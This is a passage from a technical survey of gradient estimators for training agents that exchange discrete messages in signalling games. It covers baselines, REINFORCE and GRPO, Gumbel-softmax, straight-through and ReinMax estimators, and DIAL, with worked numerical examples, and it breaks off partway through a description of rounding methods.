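where γ, between 0 and 1, decides how fast the baseline forgets. The toolkit EGG, by Kharitonov and colleagues, uses a running mean. Such a baseline costs almost nothing, but it treats all inputs alike. If a cat and a car give a loss of about 0.1 and two breeds of terrier give about 1.5, the moving average may sit near 0.8. Every message about the cat and the car then looks good, and every message about the terriers looks bad, whichever symbols the sender chose.

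An input-dependent baseline accounts for some inputs having a higher loss than others. The researcher trains a small extra network to predict the loss from the input alone, before the sender draws its message, and subtracts this prediction from the actual loss. A poor prediction leaves more variance but adds no bias. The drawback is having to train the extra network, whose predictions early in training are no better than a moving average of the loss.

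The leave-one-out baseline needs no extra network. Kool and colleagues (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, draw several outputs for the same input and use the mean loss of the others as the baseline for each one. Suppose the sender draws four messages for the car, with losses of 0.22, 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. The baseline for the last is the mean of the other three, 0.38, so its score gets a weight of 1.23. The baseline for each of the first two is 0.84, which gives a weight of −0.62. The third message's loss is close to the mean of the others, so its weight is near zero. Because the four draws are independent, each baseline is independent of the message it applies to, and the estimate stays unbiased. However, both agents have to process four messages per input. If the sender already assigns one message a high probability, the four draws may also be identical and provide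 no learning signal. Kool and colleagues therefore derived a version that never draws the same output twice, and they used it to improve the training of a network that plans routes.

### The hybrid estimator and its surrogate loss

When both agents learn by reinforcement, the receiver's random choices add variance to the sender's gradient estimate. If the receiver gives the car a probability of 0.8 and samples its choice, the same symbol earns a reward of 1 in about four rounds out of five and 0 in the rest. The hybrid estimator removes this source of variance by computing the loss directly from the receiver's probability. The symbol then produces the same loss, −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, every time.

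Schulman and colleagues showed how to obtain both agents' gradients from a single formula, which they call a surrogate loss. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2020), in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, apply it to signalling games. For one round it is

surrogate = loss(x, m) + frozen(loss(x, m) − baseline) × log p(m | x)

"Frozen" means that the software treats the bracket as a plain number and does not differentiate it. Only the receiver's weights affect the first term, so its slope is the receiver's ordinary gradient. Only the sender's weights affect the second, and its slope is the score-function estimate. Ordinary backpropagation on the surrogate therefore trains both networks in one backward pass. If the sender describes the car with its first symbol, the frozen factor is 0.22 − 0.46 = −0.24 and the slope of the log-probability with respect to the first score is 0.33.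 Their product is −0.08, as in the earlier table. The surrogate's value does not measure how well the networks are doing, so researchers have to plot the real loss to follow progress.

In one of the 2020 study's games, the sender had to use one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024 to convey an eight-bit number, some of whose bits the receiver might already know. More than half of the hybrid runs succeeded, compared with about a fifth of the pure REINFORCE runs. But the two groups also had different losses. The hybrid agents got partial credit for each bit, while the REINFORCE agents scored only if they recovered the whole number, so the gap in success rates can't be attributed to the receiver's exact gradient alone.

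### Control variates built from relaxations

A baseline is the simplest control variate, a quantity that rises and falls with the estimate and has a known average. Subtracting the control variate from the estimate and adding back its average reduces the variance without changing the mean. A baseline is a single number, so it cannot reflect how the loss varies between messages. A better control variate has to approximate the loss of each message.

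REBAR, by Tucker and colleagues, takes the approximation from a relaxation, a smooth function that replaces the jump from 0 to 1. For a single bit it works as follows:

1. The sender adds random noise to θ to get a real number z, and it sends 1 if z is at least zero and 0 otherwise.
2. It draws another real number, z′, from the values that would have produced the same bit.
3. A steep sigmoid turns z and z′ into fractions between 0 and 1, and the researcher computes the loss that each fraction would have if the sender could send it.
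4. The estimator subtracts the loss for z′ from the real loss and multiplies the difference by the score. It then adds the slope of the loss for z and subtracts the slope of the loss for z′, both of which backpropagation can supply.

The terms that involve fractions add up to zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased however crude the relaxation is. When the relaxed loss is close to the real one, the noisy part of step 4 is small and most of the gradient comes through the smooth path. Tucker and colleagues let the program adjust the relaxation's steepness during training to minimise the variance, since this cannot introduce bias. They tested REBAR on networks with layers of 200 binary units that modelled images of handwritten characters, and its variance was the lowest among the unbiased methods they compared. Each step takes twice as much computation as a plain estimate with a learned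 baseline, and using that extra time to draw a second sample for the plain estimate would halve its variance.

REBAR is awkward for signalling games because it needs the receiver's gradients and feeds the receiver fractional symbols that never occur in real play. It also needs a separate pass through the network for each layer of random units that depends on the one before, so a message of 14 symbols would need 14 passes.

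Grathwohl and colleagues removed the first restriction with RELAX. They replaced the relaxed loss with a small neural network that learns to approximate the real loss, and trained it to minimize the estimator's variance. Since the average of the estimate is fixed, reducing the variance means reducing the average squared estimate, which the program can measure from single samples. The estimate is unbiased even if the approximation is poor, and the real loss can be a black box. RELAX performed best on the harder one-bit problem. REBAR had to use a distorted parabola that sloped the wrong way over part of its range, while RELAX's learned function sloped the right way throughout. With RELAX, the sender in a pair of signalling agents could have a detailed control variate without access to the receiver's network.

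### Where bias enters

All the estimators above aim at the exact gradient, but training programs usually add components that change the target. In signalling games the most common is entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how random the sender's choice is. It is zero if the sender always sends the same symbol and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, if all symbols are equally likely. Training then minimises

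loss − λ × entropy

where λ sets the strength of the reward for randomness. The estimator remains unbiased for this new quantity, but its average is no longer the gradient of the loss.

A small λ helps because the sender learns only from what it sends. If a few lucky rounds push one symbol's probability close to 1, the sender rarely tries the alternatives and is unlikely to discover that one of them is better. Williams discussed a simple two-action learner that provably always ends up repeating a single action, possibly the worse one, even though its average step always points towards the better one. The entropy term counteracts this early commitment. For one-symbol messages, the program can calculate the term's gradient from the probabilities without sampling, so it adds no noise.

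A large λ rewards randomness more than being understood. In the one-bit example, the best policy changes from p = 0 to p = sigmoid(−0.1/λ). With λ = 0.01, p is about 0.00005, which is practically the old optimum. With λ = 0.1, p is 0.27, and with λ = 1 it is 0.475, close to a coin toss.

The change is more abrupt with a large vocabulary, because there are more symbols to spread probability over. Suppose that one symbol out of 1,024 has a loss 1 lower than all the others. If the receiver stays fixed, the sender's best policy is to use that symbol 96 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, 13 per cent with λ = 0.2, and less than 1 per cent with λ = 0.5. A receiver that gets mostly random symbols can learn little from them, so it comes to ignore them, which removes the good symbol's advantage.

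This arithmetic fits the 2020 experiments by Kharitonov and colleagues, where a small nonzero λ was crucial for success and high values prevented communication. With pure REINFORCE, they also found that a larger λ tended weakly to produce a code with higher entropy. A term that researchers add to make training work can therefore change the language they want to study. Lowering λ to zero before the end of training restores the original objective, but not necessarily the code that the agents would have developed without the term.

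A learned critic, which is a network that predicts the eventual loss, can be a second source of bias. It adds bias when its prediction replaces part of the real outcome, a practice called bootstrapping. For example, the program might use the critic's prediction to adjust the weights after the third symbol of a message, before the receiver acts. This lowers the variance because predictions fluctuate less than real results, but any systematic error in the predictions biases the gradient. Using the critic as a baseline adds no bias, even when its predictions are wrong, as long as the baseline depends only on the input and the symbols already sent.

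Clipping has a similar effect. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, takes several training steps on each batch of messages, so the sender's probabilities change after the batch is drawn. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old. As *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) explains, PPO then clips the ratio to discourage large changes to the policy. If the limit is 1.2 and the probability of a successful symbol has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3 and the sample stops contributing to the gradient. Samples do not drop out at random, so the average of the rest differs from the true gradient.

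### The same estimators in language models

Large language models write by drawing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, the prompt takes the place of the sender's input, the response is the message, and the model receives a reward at the end. The gradient estimator is derived in the same way and has the same variance problem. *ResT* (2025), a study of models that use software tools, writes the gradient with one reward multiplying the score of every token. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) attributes the noise to summing thousands of token scores per response, most of which are unrelated to the reward. Judged by length and vocabulary alone, training a language model this way should be far harder than training agents on any signalling game.

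REINFORCE works on pretrained language models largely because they have already learned to write. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, out of a very large vocabulary. They note that earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on text came from models with random or weak starting weights. In their experiments, which trained models on human preferences, REINFORCE with a learned baseline beat PPO. The final reward fell steadily as they replaced more of the real reward with a critic's forecasts, and removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference. With a strong starting point, the variance was low enough that reducing it further did not justify the added bias.

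In the calculation with N messages, signal equals noise at (1 − q)/q samples, where q is the initial probability of success. A uniform sender with one good message has q = 1/N, so it needs N − 1 samples. A pretrained model that already answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time needs between two and three, however many responses it could have written.

The baseline can be computed from a group of responses to the same prompt. PPO instead learns a critic, which *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* notes may be about as large as the language model and as hard to train. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses the group's mean reward, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. This is nearly the leave-one-out baseline, except that each response counts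 towards its own average, which shrinks the expected gradient by an eighth. GRPO also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *BNPO* (2025), this reduces the variance further when rewards vary a lot. However, the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward.

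Signalling agents can also draw groups of messages, but comparing the messages in a group reveals little at the start, because the receiver's choice hardly depends on the message. With 16 pictures, any message succeeds about one time in 16. More than a third of groups of 16 messages would therefore contain no success, and every message in them would get a weight of zero. In the other groups, the sender would reinforce messages that merely coincided with a lucky guess.

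Graded rewards ease this problem. *CoRPO* criticises the group mean because, with graded rewards, it can give a wrong response a positive weight just because the others were worse. This is a fault when training a model to be correct, but a new sender has no good message to find, so favouring the least bad one is a reasonable way to begin. The hybrid estimator makes this possible by using the receiver's confidence as the sender's reward.

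The language model's reward is also more stable. It usually comes from a program that checks answers or a reward model that stays fixed during training, whereas the sender's reward depends on a receiver that is still learning. Pretraining the sender on human text would give it the starting point it lacks, but the agents would then no longer be inventing their code from scratch.

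## Continuous relaxations, straight-through gradients and their bias

The score-function estimator does not use the receiver's gradients, which measure how the loss would change if the message changed slightly. Relaxation methods replace each symbol with a blend of symbols during training, so that messages can change slightly and these gradients can be used.

### Drawing a symbol by taking a maximum

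The first step is to rewrite the random draw. For each symbol k, the computer draws a number u_k uniformly between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise:

g_k = −ln(−ln u_k)

Noise of this kind is called Gumbel noise, after the statistician Emil Gumbel. The sender adds it to the log-probability of each symbol and sends the symbol with the largest total:

symbol sent = the k with the largest log p_k + g_k

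This procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, sends each symbol with exactly its softmax probability. The term −ln u_k can be thought of as the random waiting time until an alarm rings, with an average wait of 1. Dividing it by p_k gives the waiting time for an alarm that rings at rate p_k. The total for symbol k is minus the logarithm of that waiting time, so the symbol with the largest total is the one whose alarm rings first. The chance that a given alarm rings first is its share of the combined rate, which is p_k because the rates sum to 1.

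The sender that describes the car has scores of 2, 1 and 0. It can add the noise directly to these scores, because each score differs from its log-probability by the same constant. If the random numbers are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, the noise is 0.09, 2.25 and −0.19, and the totals are 2.09, 3.25 and −0.19. The sender therefore sends the second symbol, although its probability is only 0.24.

The noise does not depend on the sender's weights, which only shift the totals up or down. The maximum is still a step function, and it is the only remaining obstacle to backpropagation.

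### Softening the maximum

Two groups removed that obstacle independently in November 2016. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, both replaced the maximum with a softmax:

y_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / sum over all symbols j of exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a positive number that the researcher chooses. The result is a list of shares that add up to 1, and the receiver reads the average of its learned lists for the symbols, weighted by these shares. The draw above gives the following blends:

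| Temperature | First share | Second share | Third share | Slope of the second share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.219 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.744 | 0.024 | 0.191 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.0001 |

The last column gives the slope of the second share with respect to the second score. At a temperature of 5, the message is a mixture that does not resemble any symbol. At 0.1, it is almost exactly the second symbol, but the slope has nearly fallen to zero, its value for a real symbol.

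At low temperatures, most draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient and a few contribute a great deal, because the slope is large only when the top two totals are close. If they are equal, the slope is 0.25/τ, or 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), a study of simulations with many interacting agents, attributes the gradient's high variance to dividing by τ, which amplifies the Gumbel noise.

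### What the temperature trades

The one-bit example shows both sides of the trade-off. With two symbols the relaxed bit is a fraction,

y = sigmoid((θ + noise)/τ)

where the noise is the difference between two Gumbel draws. During training the loss is (y − 0.45)². The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the gradient estimate at p = 0.5, where the true gradient is 0.025, and then the point at which training would settle.

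| Temperature | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Final p | Training loss | Loss with real bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.214 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.38 | 0.082 | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

At a temperature of 10, the sender's messages cluster around the ideal fraction of 0.45 and the training loss is close to zero, but the loss with real bits is 0.214. This is lower than the 0.240 at a temperature of 1 only because the ideal fraction in this example happens to be nearer to the better bit. The relaxed loss has its minimum at p = 0 only at temperatures of 0.1 or less, where the noise is more than twice that of the score-function estimator without a baseline.

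Researchers can start with a high temperature and lower it. Jang and colleagues did this in one experiment, stopping at 0.5, and kept the temperature at 1 in another. Maddison and colleagues used fixed temperatures and did not find that lowering them during training mattered much. They proved that with n symbols, a blend in the interior is never the most likely kind of message if the temperature is 1/(n − 1) or less. For a vocabulary of 10,000, that limit is about 0.0001, which would leave most draws with no usable slope. The limit is conservative, because blends become more sharply peaked as the number of symbols grows, and the temperatures that worked best were above it, at 1 for four symbols and two thirds for eight.

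### Training on blends, testing on symbols

Relaxed messages can also carry more information than discrete ones, which parallels the gap between the two loss columns. Suppose a sender with a single bit has to tell the receiver which of four equally likely states it saw. With relaxed messages and little noise, it can send about 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 or 0.9, and the receiver can learn to tell all four apart. If the message must be 0 or 1, it can distinguish only two states, so the receiver can be right at most half the time. Maddison and colleagues warn that a relaxed symbol can convey much more than the log₂ n bits that a choice among n symbols allows, and that performance drops once the symbols are discrete.

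The receiver may also fail because it was never trained on pure symbols. Havrylov and Titov saw success fall when they switched from blends to symbols, and they point out that a recurrent receiver can behave quite differently on the two. Kharitonov and colleagues also trained on blends and tested with the sender's highest-scoring symbol, and the training temperature affected the code that emerged.

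*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) measured how the mismatch affects the rewards of communicating agents. Each agent saw a number, broadcast a message made of bits, and then had to say whether everyone had seen the same number. With three agents and four possible numbers, most methods came very close to the maximum reward of 3, but agents trained on Gumbel-softmax blends did not. This problem disappeared when agents received real bits during training, while the gradient still came from the blend. With five agents and 256 numbers, using real bits this way raised the average reward by 0.176 out of a possible 5. It did not help in a harder game, where one agent had to direct another to a landmark and the plain blends were among the best methods.

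Other evidence suggests that training with blends can be worthwhile despite the mismatch. Jang and colleagues trained networks to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 20 symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and tested every network with discrete symbols. Networks trained with blends reached a loss of 101.5, compared with 107.8 for the version that sent real symbols during training and 110.6 for the score-function estimator. But these networks read all 20 symbols at once, so an unfamiliar input could not disturb a memory needed for later symbols. In similar tests by Maddison and colleagues, however, score-function estimators with strong baselines beat the relaxation when the layers between the symbols were linear, and generally lost when they were not.

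### Symbols forwards, slopes backwards

The straight-through estimator keeps the real symbol in the message and changes only the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss at the symbol that the sender sent, and then continues into the sender as if the symbol had been a smooth function of the scores. For a single bit the plain version is

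estimate = slope of the loss at b × slope of p with respect to θ

Bengio and colleagues tested the straight-through estimator on a network for recognising handwritten digits, in which 2,000 random binary switches turned parts of the network on or off. The test error was 1.39 per cent with the straight-through estimator, 1.89 per cent with the score-function estimator, and 1.60 per cent for the best of three networks without random binary switches. They said the straight-through estimator's good performance was a surprise.

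In the one-bit example the slope of the loss is 2(b − 0.45), which is 1.1 if the sender sends 1 and −0.9 if it sends 0. The slope of p is p(1 − p). This gives:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after sending 1 | 0.275 | 0.176 |
| Estimate after sending 0 | −0.225 | −0.144 |
| Average estimate | 0.025 | −0.080 |
| True gradient | 0.025 | 0.016 |

At p = 0.5 the average is exactly right. At p = 0.2 it is five times too large and has the wrong sign, so gradient descent raises p when it should lower it. More samples would only make the sender more certain of the wrong direction. The average for any p is

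average estimate = 2(p − 0.45) × p(1 − p)

This is zero at p = 0.45, where training settles with a loss of 0.2475. The lowest possible loss is 0.2025, so a sender that starts at p = 0.5, where the loss is 0.2525, makes only a tenth of the possible improvement.

The formula is also the exact gradient of (p − 0.45)², the loss the sender would have if it could transmit p. After the sender transmits 0, the estimated gradient pushes p up, because the loss would fall as the message increased from 0 to 0.45. But the only larger message the sender can transmit is 1, which gives a higher loss than 0.

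Bengio and colleagues wrote that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of random units, but not necessarily for more layers. The example has only one unit, yet the average estimate has the wrong sign for every p below 0.45.

Changing the estimator or removing the sender's randomness does not fix the bias in the one-bit example. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers use the name "straight-through" both for the estimator above and for a cruder one that replaces the slope of the step with 1. Bengio and colleagues got better results with the cruder version. In the one-bit example it drops the factor p(1 − p), which is always positive, so training still settles at 0.45. A sender without randomness, which sends 1 whenever θ is positive, reaches about the same value. Each 1 lowers θ by 1.1 times the learning rate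 and each 0 raises it by 0.9 times the learning rate, so θ hovers around zero and the sender sends 1 in 45 per cent of rounds.

In the example at p = 0.5, the straight-through estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25, twice that of the score-function estimator without a baseline. The variance advantage that straight-through estimates are known for appears with longer messages. If the loss is a sum over independent bits, the slope for one bit does not depend on the others, so the standard deviation stays at 0.25 for any number of bits. The score-function estimator becomes noisier with every added bit, even with the mean loss as a baseline, and its standard deviation passes 0.25 at about 100 bits.

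### When the bias does no harm

The true gradient depends on the difference in loss between each pair of symbols. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, proved that the plain straight-through estimator replaces this difference, on average, with a linear approximation, which is the slope at the symbol sent multiplied by the distance to the other symbol. This causes the bias, which disappears if the loss is linear between symbols. In the one-bit example, the true difference between sending 1 and sending 0 is 0.1, but the approximation gives −0.9 at one bit value and 1.1 at the other. The two errors cancel only when the sender sends both bits equally often.

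A signalling game can be kinder than this. In the game with the cat and the car, the receiver gave the car probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 after the three symbols. Suppose that its match scores are weighted sums of the numbers it has learned for the symbol, so that a blend of two symbols produces scores in between. The average straight-through gradient is then:

| Sender's score | True slope | Average straight-through slope |
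|---|---|---|
| First | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Second | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The sizes are wrong, but every sign is right, so the sender learns to prefer the first symbol. The estimates are also much less noisy. For the first score, the three possible estimates are −0.08, −0.20 and −0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the score-function estimator with a baseline. Whichever symbol the sender tries, the update makes the first symbol, which is the best one, more likely, because it uses the receiver's slopes, which already indicate that moving towards that symbol would help.

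The two examples differ in what happens near the best symbol. In the car example, mixing some of the second symbol into the first immediately makes the receiver less sure of the car, so the slope at the first symbol keeps the sender there. In the one-bit example, mixing some 1 into the 0 lowers the loss, so the slope pushes the sender away from its best message. The bias is therefore likely to be harmless if no nearby blend beats the best symbol. More generally, training can tolerate errors in the gradient's size and direction as long as the estimate points less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. Havrylov and Titov checked this condition in their game.

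A deep receiver may not respond sensibly to fractional symbols, because it reads only discrete ones during straight-through training. Yet the estimator relies on the slopes of that response. Experiments with other networks suggest that the layers after the random choice matter. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) studied networks whose neurons are noisy physical devices. Test accuracy stayed below about 93 per cent with the straight-through estimator in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98 per cent when it was used only at the output, with a different estimator in the hidden layer. A sender's symbols resemble the hidden layer more than the output, because a whole receiver lies between them and the loss.

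The way researchers choose messages at test time can also hide the bias. A one-bit sender that has settled at p = 0.45 sends a 1 almost half the time when its messages are sampled. If it always sends the likelier bit, it sends 0 and reaches the best possible loss, although p is only slightly below the 0.5 threshold at which the likelier bit would change. A study can therefore report better results than the learned policy achieves when sampled.

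### Adding Gumbel noise to the backward pass

Jang and colleagues combined the Gumbel-softmax relaxation with straight-through gradients in the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The sender adds Gumbel noise to each symbol's score and sends the symbol with the highest total. The backward pass uses the gradient of the blend that the same noise would have produced. The receiver reads only discrete symbols, so the mismatch between training and testing disappears. Because the temperature no longer affects the message, researchers can set it higher than they could with blends.

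*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a study of image generators that work with discrete tokens, argues that part of the bias remains even as the temperature approaches zero, because the forward pass uses one message and the backward pass another. In the single-bit example, relaxed messages give the receiver slopes from the whole range between 0 and 1, and at low temperatures these average to the true difference in loss. Straight-through messages give slopes only from the two ends, and their average tends to half the sum of the two end slopes. For the squared loss this happens to be exactly right, since (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1. If the loss is the cube of the distance from 0.45, the result is 0.15, while the true difference is 0.075. That error would not matter much, since the sign is correct, but other losses could reverse the sign.

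Low temperatures also make this estimator noisy. At p = 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, its standard deviation in the one-bit example is about 0.65, or 26 times the true gradient. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) presents a method, Gumbel-Rao, that reduces this variance. Many different noise values lead the sender to the same symbol, and so give the receiver the same input, but each produces a different slope on the backward pass. Gumbel-Rao draws the symbol first, then averages the slope over many noise values that would have led to it. This lowers the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its mean or requiring extra runs of the receiver. The paper describes the gains as sometimes modest, and largest with low temperatures or small batches.

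### Using the slopes at both ends

ReinMax, the estimator that Liu and colleagues proposed, reduces the bias instead. It replaces the straight-line forecast from one symbol with a forecast based on the average of the slopes at both:

loss(i) − loss(j) ≈ ½ × (slope at i + slope at j) × (i − j)

In each round, the estimator uses only the slope at the symbol sent, reweighted so that each pair of symbols contributes the right average over many rounds. For a single bit, the estimate is half the slope at b, multiplied by 1 − p after a 1 and by p after a 0. In the running example at p = 0.2, the two possible estimates are 0.44 and −0.09, and their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.016, which is the true gradient. The estimator is unbiased for any loss that is quadratic between symbols. However, its estimates are noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.21 at p = 0.2, compared with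 0.13 for the plain straight-through estimator.

Liu and colleagues ran almost the same test, with 128 bits, a target of 0.45 for each, and exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3 in the loss. ReinMax came close to the optimum in all three cases and converged fastest. The plain straight-through estimator did poorly each time, as the calculation above predicts for an exponent of 2. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax and Gumbel-Rao finished close to ReinMax but converged more slowly.

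They then trained networks to compress pictures of digits into discrete symbols, using six combinations of vocabulary and message length. The average training losses, where lower is better, were:

| Estimator | Average loss |
|---|---|
| ReinMax | 103.2 |
| Gapped straight-through | 104.3 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 105.2 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 107.1 |
| Plain straight-through | 116.7 |

The gapped version replaces the random noise with a fixed margin between the score of the symbol sent and the scores of the others. It did well on pictures but failed on the 128-bit problem. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that it behaves like the plain estimator when the best policy is to send one symbol almost always. A sender with a settled code has such a policy, so the good result on pictures may not carry over to signalling games. The methods scored more alike on a third task,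 parsing nested lists, where ReinMax reached a test accuracy of 68.1 per cent and the other four scored between 66.3 and 67.3.

How ReinMax compares with unbiased estimators depends on the size of the problem. With two layers of 200 binary units and three evaluations per step, ReinMax reached a loss of 97.8 on the digits, compared with 100.5 for the best unbiased method and 102.0 for RELAX. On simpler problems, with few variables or large batches, Liu and colleagues found that score-function methods did better. They attribute ReinMax's advantage on harder problems to the extra information in the slopes. These findings agree only loosely with an earlier paper, *MuProp* (2015), which introduced an unbiased estimator that also uses the receiver's slopes. *MuProp* reported clear gains over the straight-through estimator on certain tasks and concluded that unbiased methods are more reliable.

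Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured how much noise ReinMax adds in reducing bias. On a small picture-compression network, the gradient's standard deviation was 7.4 with ReinMax and 2.7 with the plain straight-through estimator. They proposed either putting the Gumbel-Rao average into the noisy part of ReinMax or using that average to build a control variate. Both changes lower the variance but bring back a little bias.

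The two new versions improved only slightly on ReinMax. With eight symbols from a vocabulary of 64, they reduced the test loss from 103.4 to 102.8 and 103.0, while the plain straight-through estimator's loss was 115.5. The lowest-variance version did best with vocabularies of 16 and 64, the two largest tested, and Wang and Bui conclude that low variance matters more as problems grow and low bias matters more when they are small. That would favour low-variance methods in signalling games with thousands of symbols, but those vocabularies are far larger than any they tested, and their networks did not have to coordinate with a separate agent.

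Combining two slopes may not be able to remove much more bias. Wang and Bui tried weighting the two slopes unequally, but equal weights worked best. A more accurate forecast would use the slope halfway between two symbols, but then the receiver would have to process a message that no sender can send. The alternative is to calculate how the slopes change, which takes too much computation for large networks.

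## Noisy, rounded and codebook messages

A Gumbel-softmax sender starts with a probability for every symbol. Another family of methods starts with a list of real numbers, which ordinary backpropagation can handle, and then makes the list discrete by adding noise, rounding it or replacing it with the nearest entry in a table. Most of these methods train both agents as one network, so they need access to the receiver's gradients.

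### Noise in training, a threshold in use

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL. For each bit of the message, the sender's network computes a real number m, the activation. During training the receiver reads

message = sigmoid(m + noise)

where the noise comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, usually set to 2. After training, the receiver reads 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise does not depend on the sender's weights and the sigmoid is smooth, so the receiver's gradient passes back to the sender during training.

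The threshold does little harm if the training messages were already close to 0 or 1, and the noise is there to push them towards those values. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same noise changes the message more in the middle. With σ = 2, noise of one standard deviation either way turns an activation of 0 into a message of 0.12 or 0.88, but an activation of 8 still gives 0.998 or more. If the sender used activations of −1 and 1 for two different states, the receiver could tell them apart only 69 per cent of the time, and moving them further apart would reduce its loss. Gradient descent therefore moves the activations outwards to the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the messages are close to 0 or 1.

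Noise alone would not be enough, because without the sigmoid the sender could use activations of 0, 20, 40 and 60, which are so far apart that the noise would hardly matter. The sigmoid turns the last three into almost the same message.

Foerster and colleagues found that adding noise split the activations, which otherwise clustered around the centre, into two groups. They relate this result to the question of why human language is discrete. *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (2016), which applied DIAL to the guessing game, describes the resulting messages as almost discrete. But the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 at an activation of 0 to about 0.0003 at 8, so a sender that has settled on the wrong bit gets very little gradient to correct it.

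### The switch riddle and the digit games

Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL with reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), which passes no gradients between agents. RIAL uses Q-learning, in which a network predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, and it treats sending a message as an action. The agent chooses at random 5 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the action and message with the highest predictions. Training then corrects the predictions for what it picked. The researchers tested both methods with a single network shared by all the agents and with a separate network for each.

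One test was a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes one of them, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can leave the switch on or off, and can announce that everyone has now visited the room. A correct announcement earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The switch is the prisoners' only means of communication, and it holds one bit.

With three prisoners, all four combinations learned the best policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with shared weights learned it much faster than RIAL. DIAL found a simple code. From the third day on, if the game is still running, the switch records whether one or two prisoners have been in the room. A newcomer who learns that two others have been there makes the announcement.

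With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights again did best. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with shared weights, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. Those agents shared their weights, however, so part of RIAL's failure may come from having to train four networks separately.

The other tests used handwritten digits. In the multi-step game, two agents each see a digit, exchange one bit at a time for four steps, and then guess each other's digit. DIAL with shared weights reached the best possible score by inventing a four-bit binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In the colour-digit game, each agent sees a red or green digit and can send only one bit, to convey either the colour or whether the digit is odd or even. The rewards favour the second use. DIAL again did better than RIAL, which fluctuated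 around poor codes.

An appendix to *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains the second failure with a smaller game. The sender and receiver each see one bit, and the receiver chooses a third. The reward is 1 if the sum of the three bits is even and −1 if it is odd. As long as the receiver's choice doesn't depend on the message, every message earns 1 half the time and −1 the other half. RIAL's sender correctly predicts an average reward of zero for each message, so it doesn't learn to send different messages for the two values of its bit. DIAL multiplies the receiver's prediction error by the slope of that prediction with respect to the message. This slope depends on what the receiver saw and did, so it can change sign along with the reward, and the products need not cancel.

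Another appendix shows how the noise level and the task interact. In the multi-step game with σ = 0.5, four bits are enough for ten digits, and the agents scored at least as well with the threshold as they had in training. When the researchers allowed only one bit, the score with the threshold was about 70 per cent of the training score. The agents had learned to encode extra information in intermediate values, which the threshold destroyed. More noise prevents this, and with σ above 2 the receiver can reliably distinguish only two values.

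DIAL assumes central training, in which one program has access to all the agents' networks and can send real numbers between them. It also assumes that the channel is differentiable during training, so the researcher has to know what noise it adds. But it handles large sets of messages well, since ten activations give 1,024 messages, whereas RIAL needs a separate prediction for each message. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used DIAL as the common framework for comparing ways to make messages discrete. Foerster and colleagues compared DIAL with Q-learning only, so their comparison doesn't show how a score-function sender with a good baseline would have done.

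### Rounding

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, dropped the noise and simply rounded the message. The procedure has four steps:

1. The sender produces a list of real numbers.
2. The program rescales them to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It divides each number by a step size, which is 1 divided by the number of allowed values, and rounds the result to a whole number.
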